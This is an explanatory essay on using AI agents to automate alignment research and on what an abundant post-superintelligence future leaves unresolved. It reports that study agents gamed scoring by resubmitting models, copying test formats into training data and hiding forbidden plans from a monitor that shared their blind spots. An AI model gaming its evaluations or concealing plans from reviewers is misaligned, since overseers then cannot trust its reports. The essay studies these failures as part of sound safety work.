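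A weaker helper may avoid the circle, because people can check its work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes aiming first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an alignment MVP, and Carlsmith thinks the MVP is much easier to build. People could keep supervising it, so they wouldn't have to hand over the research completely.

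*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a plan might continue. Researchers first establish that Agent 0 isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. Agent 0 then helps them find out whether Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor may be able to do the work needed to align it.

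An Anthropic study has tried the part of this research that is easiest to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time, and received a score from a separate program. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

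share = (new result − old result) ÷ (perfect result − old result)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has made half of the possible improvement. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method that didn't improve the model's score on one of them scored zero overall. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

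For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests they will exploit a narrow measure if given one.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, each given up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A fairer sign of the agents' ability is that they did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

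Another experiment resembled one step from Agent N to Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated scenarios testing for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some training relevant to alignment, which may have contributed to its score.

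Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents copied the format of a test into their training data, or tried to hide from the reviewer that a plan was forbidden. None of this affected the reported methods, but 2.4% is only the share that the monitoring caught. Opus 4.8 powered the agents, approved their methods and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

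The study depended on people who had already identified the faults and written tests for them. Nobody can do that for a fault that first appears in a superintelligence. Researchers also can't put a dangerous system in charge of something important just to see whether it misbehaves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. People are often bad at such judgments. An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers don't notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

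Another problem is how to combine evidence from papers that may share a mistake. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each of which finds the next model safe and has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. A safety report based on the first calculation would then greatly understate the risk. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment people might discover it only after they had deployed the system.

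Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is like philosophy, where experiments can't settle much and people have a poor record of agreeing. He hopes that automated researchers will first do a huge amount of the testable work, including work on how to evaluate the rest. The plan is reasonable but takes time, and AI companies may not wait. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that research that makes AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate, because revenue and other objective measures show whether it works and developers can recover from a failure.

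So early AI systems can help people work on alignment without an aligned superintelligence already existing, wherever people can check the systems' answers. Nobody knows whether that is enough to reach an aligned superintelligence, and OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control.

### What abundance leaves open

Even if a system were aligned and stayed under control, the people in charge of it could use it to rule everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, includes this among the "grand challenges" that would follow from AI that can accelerate research. Others include new weapons, races to claim resources in space, and the question of how to treat digital beings that may have moral status. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect great benefits, such as much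 longer healthy lives and better tools for cooperation, but argue that people have to meet the challenges to enjoy these benefits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, 60 years' worth of new inventions would arrive in the three years a parliament might need to pass a law. Advanced AI could help draft the law faster. But some decisions, such as who controls the first superintelligence, may come too early to delegate to advanced AI.

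Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even if people get through all this and everyone is rich, free and happy, the future could fall far short of the best one people could achieve. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people, no war, hardly any suffering and a restored natural world. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

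Their first reason is historical. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. These practices came more from people's moral beliefs than from a lack of resources, and often even the victims didn't recognise them as wrong. A rich society could make a similar mistake with digital beings. It may wrong a huge population if it treats them as property, but if it gives them all a vote, they may soon outnumber people and take over the government. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answer, but they argue that no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

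Theories of wellbeing would also matter more. Today a philosopher who values only pleasant experiences and one who also values knowledge and friendship can both support better schools and hospitals. If technology could create beings that are permanently blissful but know nothing and have no friends, the first philosopher might want as many of these beings as possible, while the second might think creating them a terrible waste.

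Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that one bad factor ruins the total. With five factors scored from 0 to 1:

Future X: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

Future Y: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078

X has a higher average score than Y (0.74 versus 0.60), but Y is the better future. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value is about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

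The model illustrates their view but doesn't show that it's true. Adding the factors instead of multiplying them would make good futures look much easier to reach. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than nothing, and including those futures would make the outlook bleaker.

Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the view has an uncomfortable consequence. If common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse that gamble, which is a reason to doubt the scale. They could also accept the scale and still be delighted with a future that scores low on it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor warns against imagining such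 futures as barren, since even today's world without its harms might score very low.

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom, who gave superintelligence its best-known definition, considers what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Besides losing their jobs, they would have little practical reason to exercise if a drug kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could supply the knowledge. Bostrom thinks people could still find purpose in goals they set themselves, as players do in a game, and in commitments to one another. Chess offers some support for this, because millions of people still play it although computers have been far better for decades. But most chess players also have jobs and families that need them, so their example can't show whether games would give people enough purpose on their own.

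### Whose acceptance would make the advice binding?

Someone who expects superintelligence to solve everything can reply that it would be wiser as well as cleverer than people, and could advise them on what to want. It might notice that two sides disagree only because one has its facts wrong, or find a moral argument that people have missed for centuries. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a society might reach a narrow moral target if most people come to hold the right view and act on it, or if those who hold it compromise with the rest, and a wise adviser could help with both.

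Before acting on a superintelligence's philosophical advice, people would have to recognise that it was wise. They couldn't check it line by line, as they can a proof. Finding it convincing wouldn't be enough, because a system that could convince people of anything would be just as convincing when it was wrong.

Even good advice can't settle a dispute unless people accept it. Suppose the system advises the three groups to build hospitals, but Groups 1 and 3 would rather have the dividend. If its reasons persuade them to rank hospitals first, hospitals will win an ordinary vote. If not, someone has to decide whether to overrule two thirds of the population, and the system's intelligence doesn't give anyone the right to do that.

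The groups could instead agree beforehand to follow the advice, as two companies may agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling. The ruling binds the companies because they consented to it, however clever the arbitrator is. For a whole society, the agreement would have to specify who takes part, what happens to people who refuse, and whether anyone can withdraw after an unwelcome ruling. Other countries affected by the decision would also want a say, and future generations couldn't consent. A superintelligence could draft the agreement, but it wouldn't bind the three groups until they accepted it.
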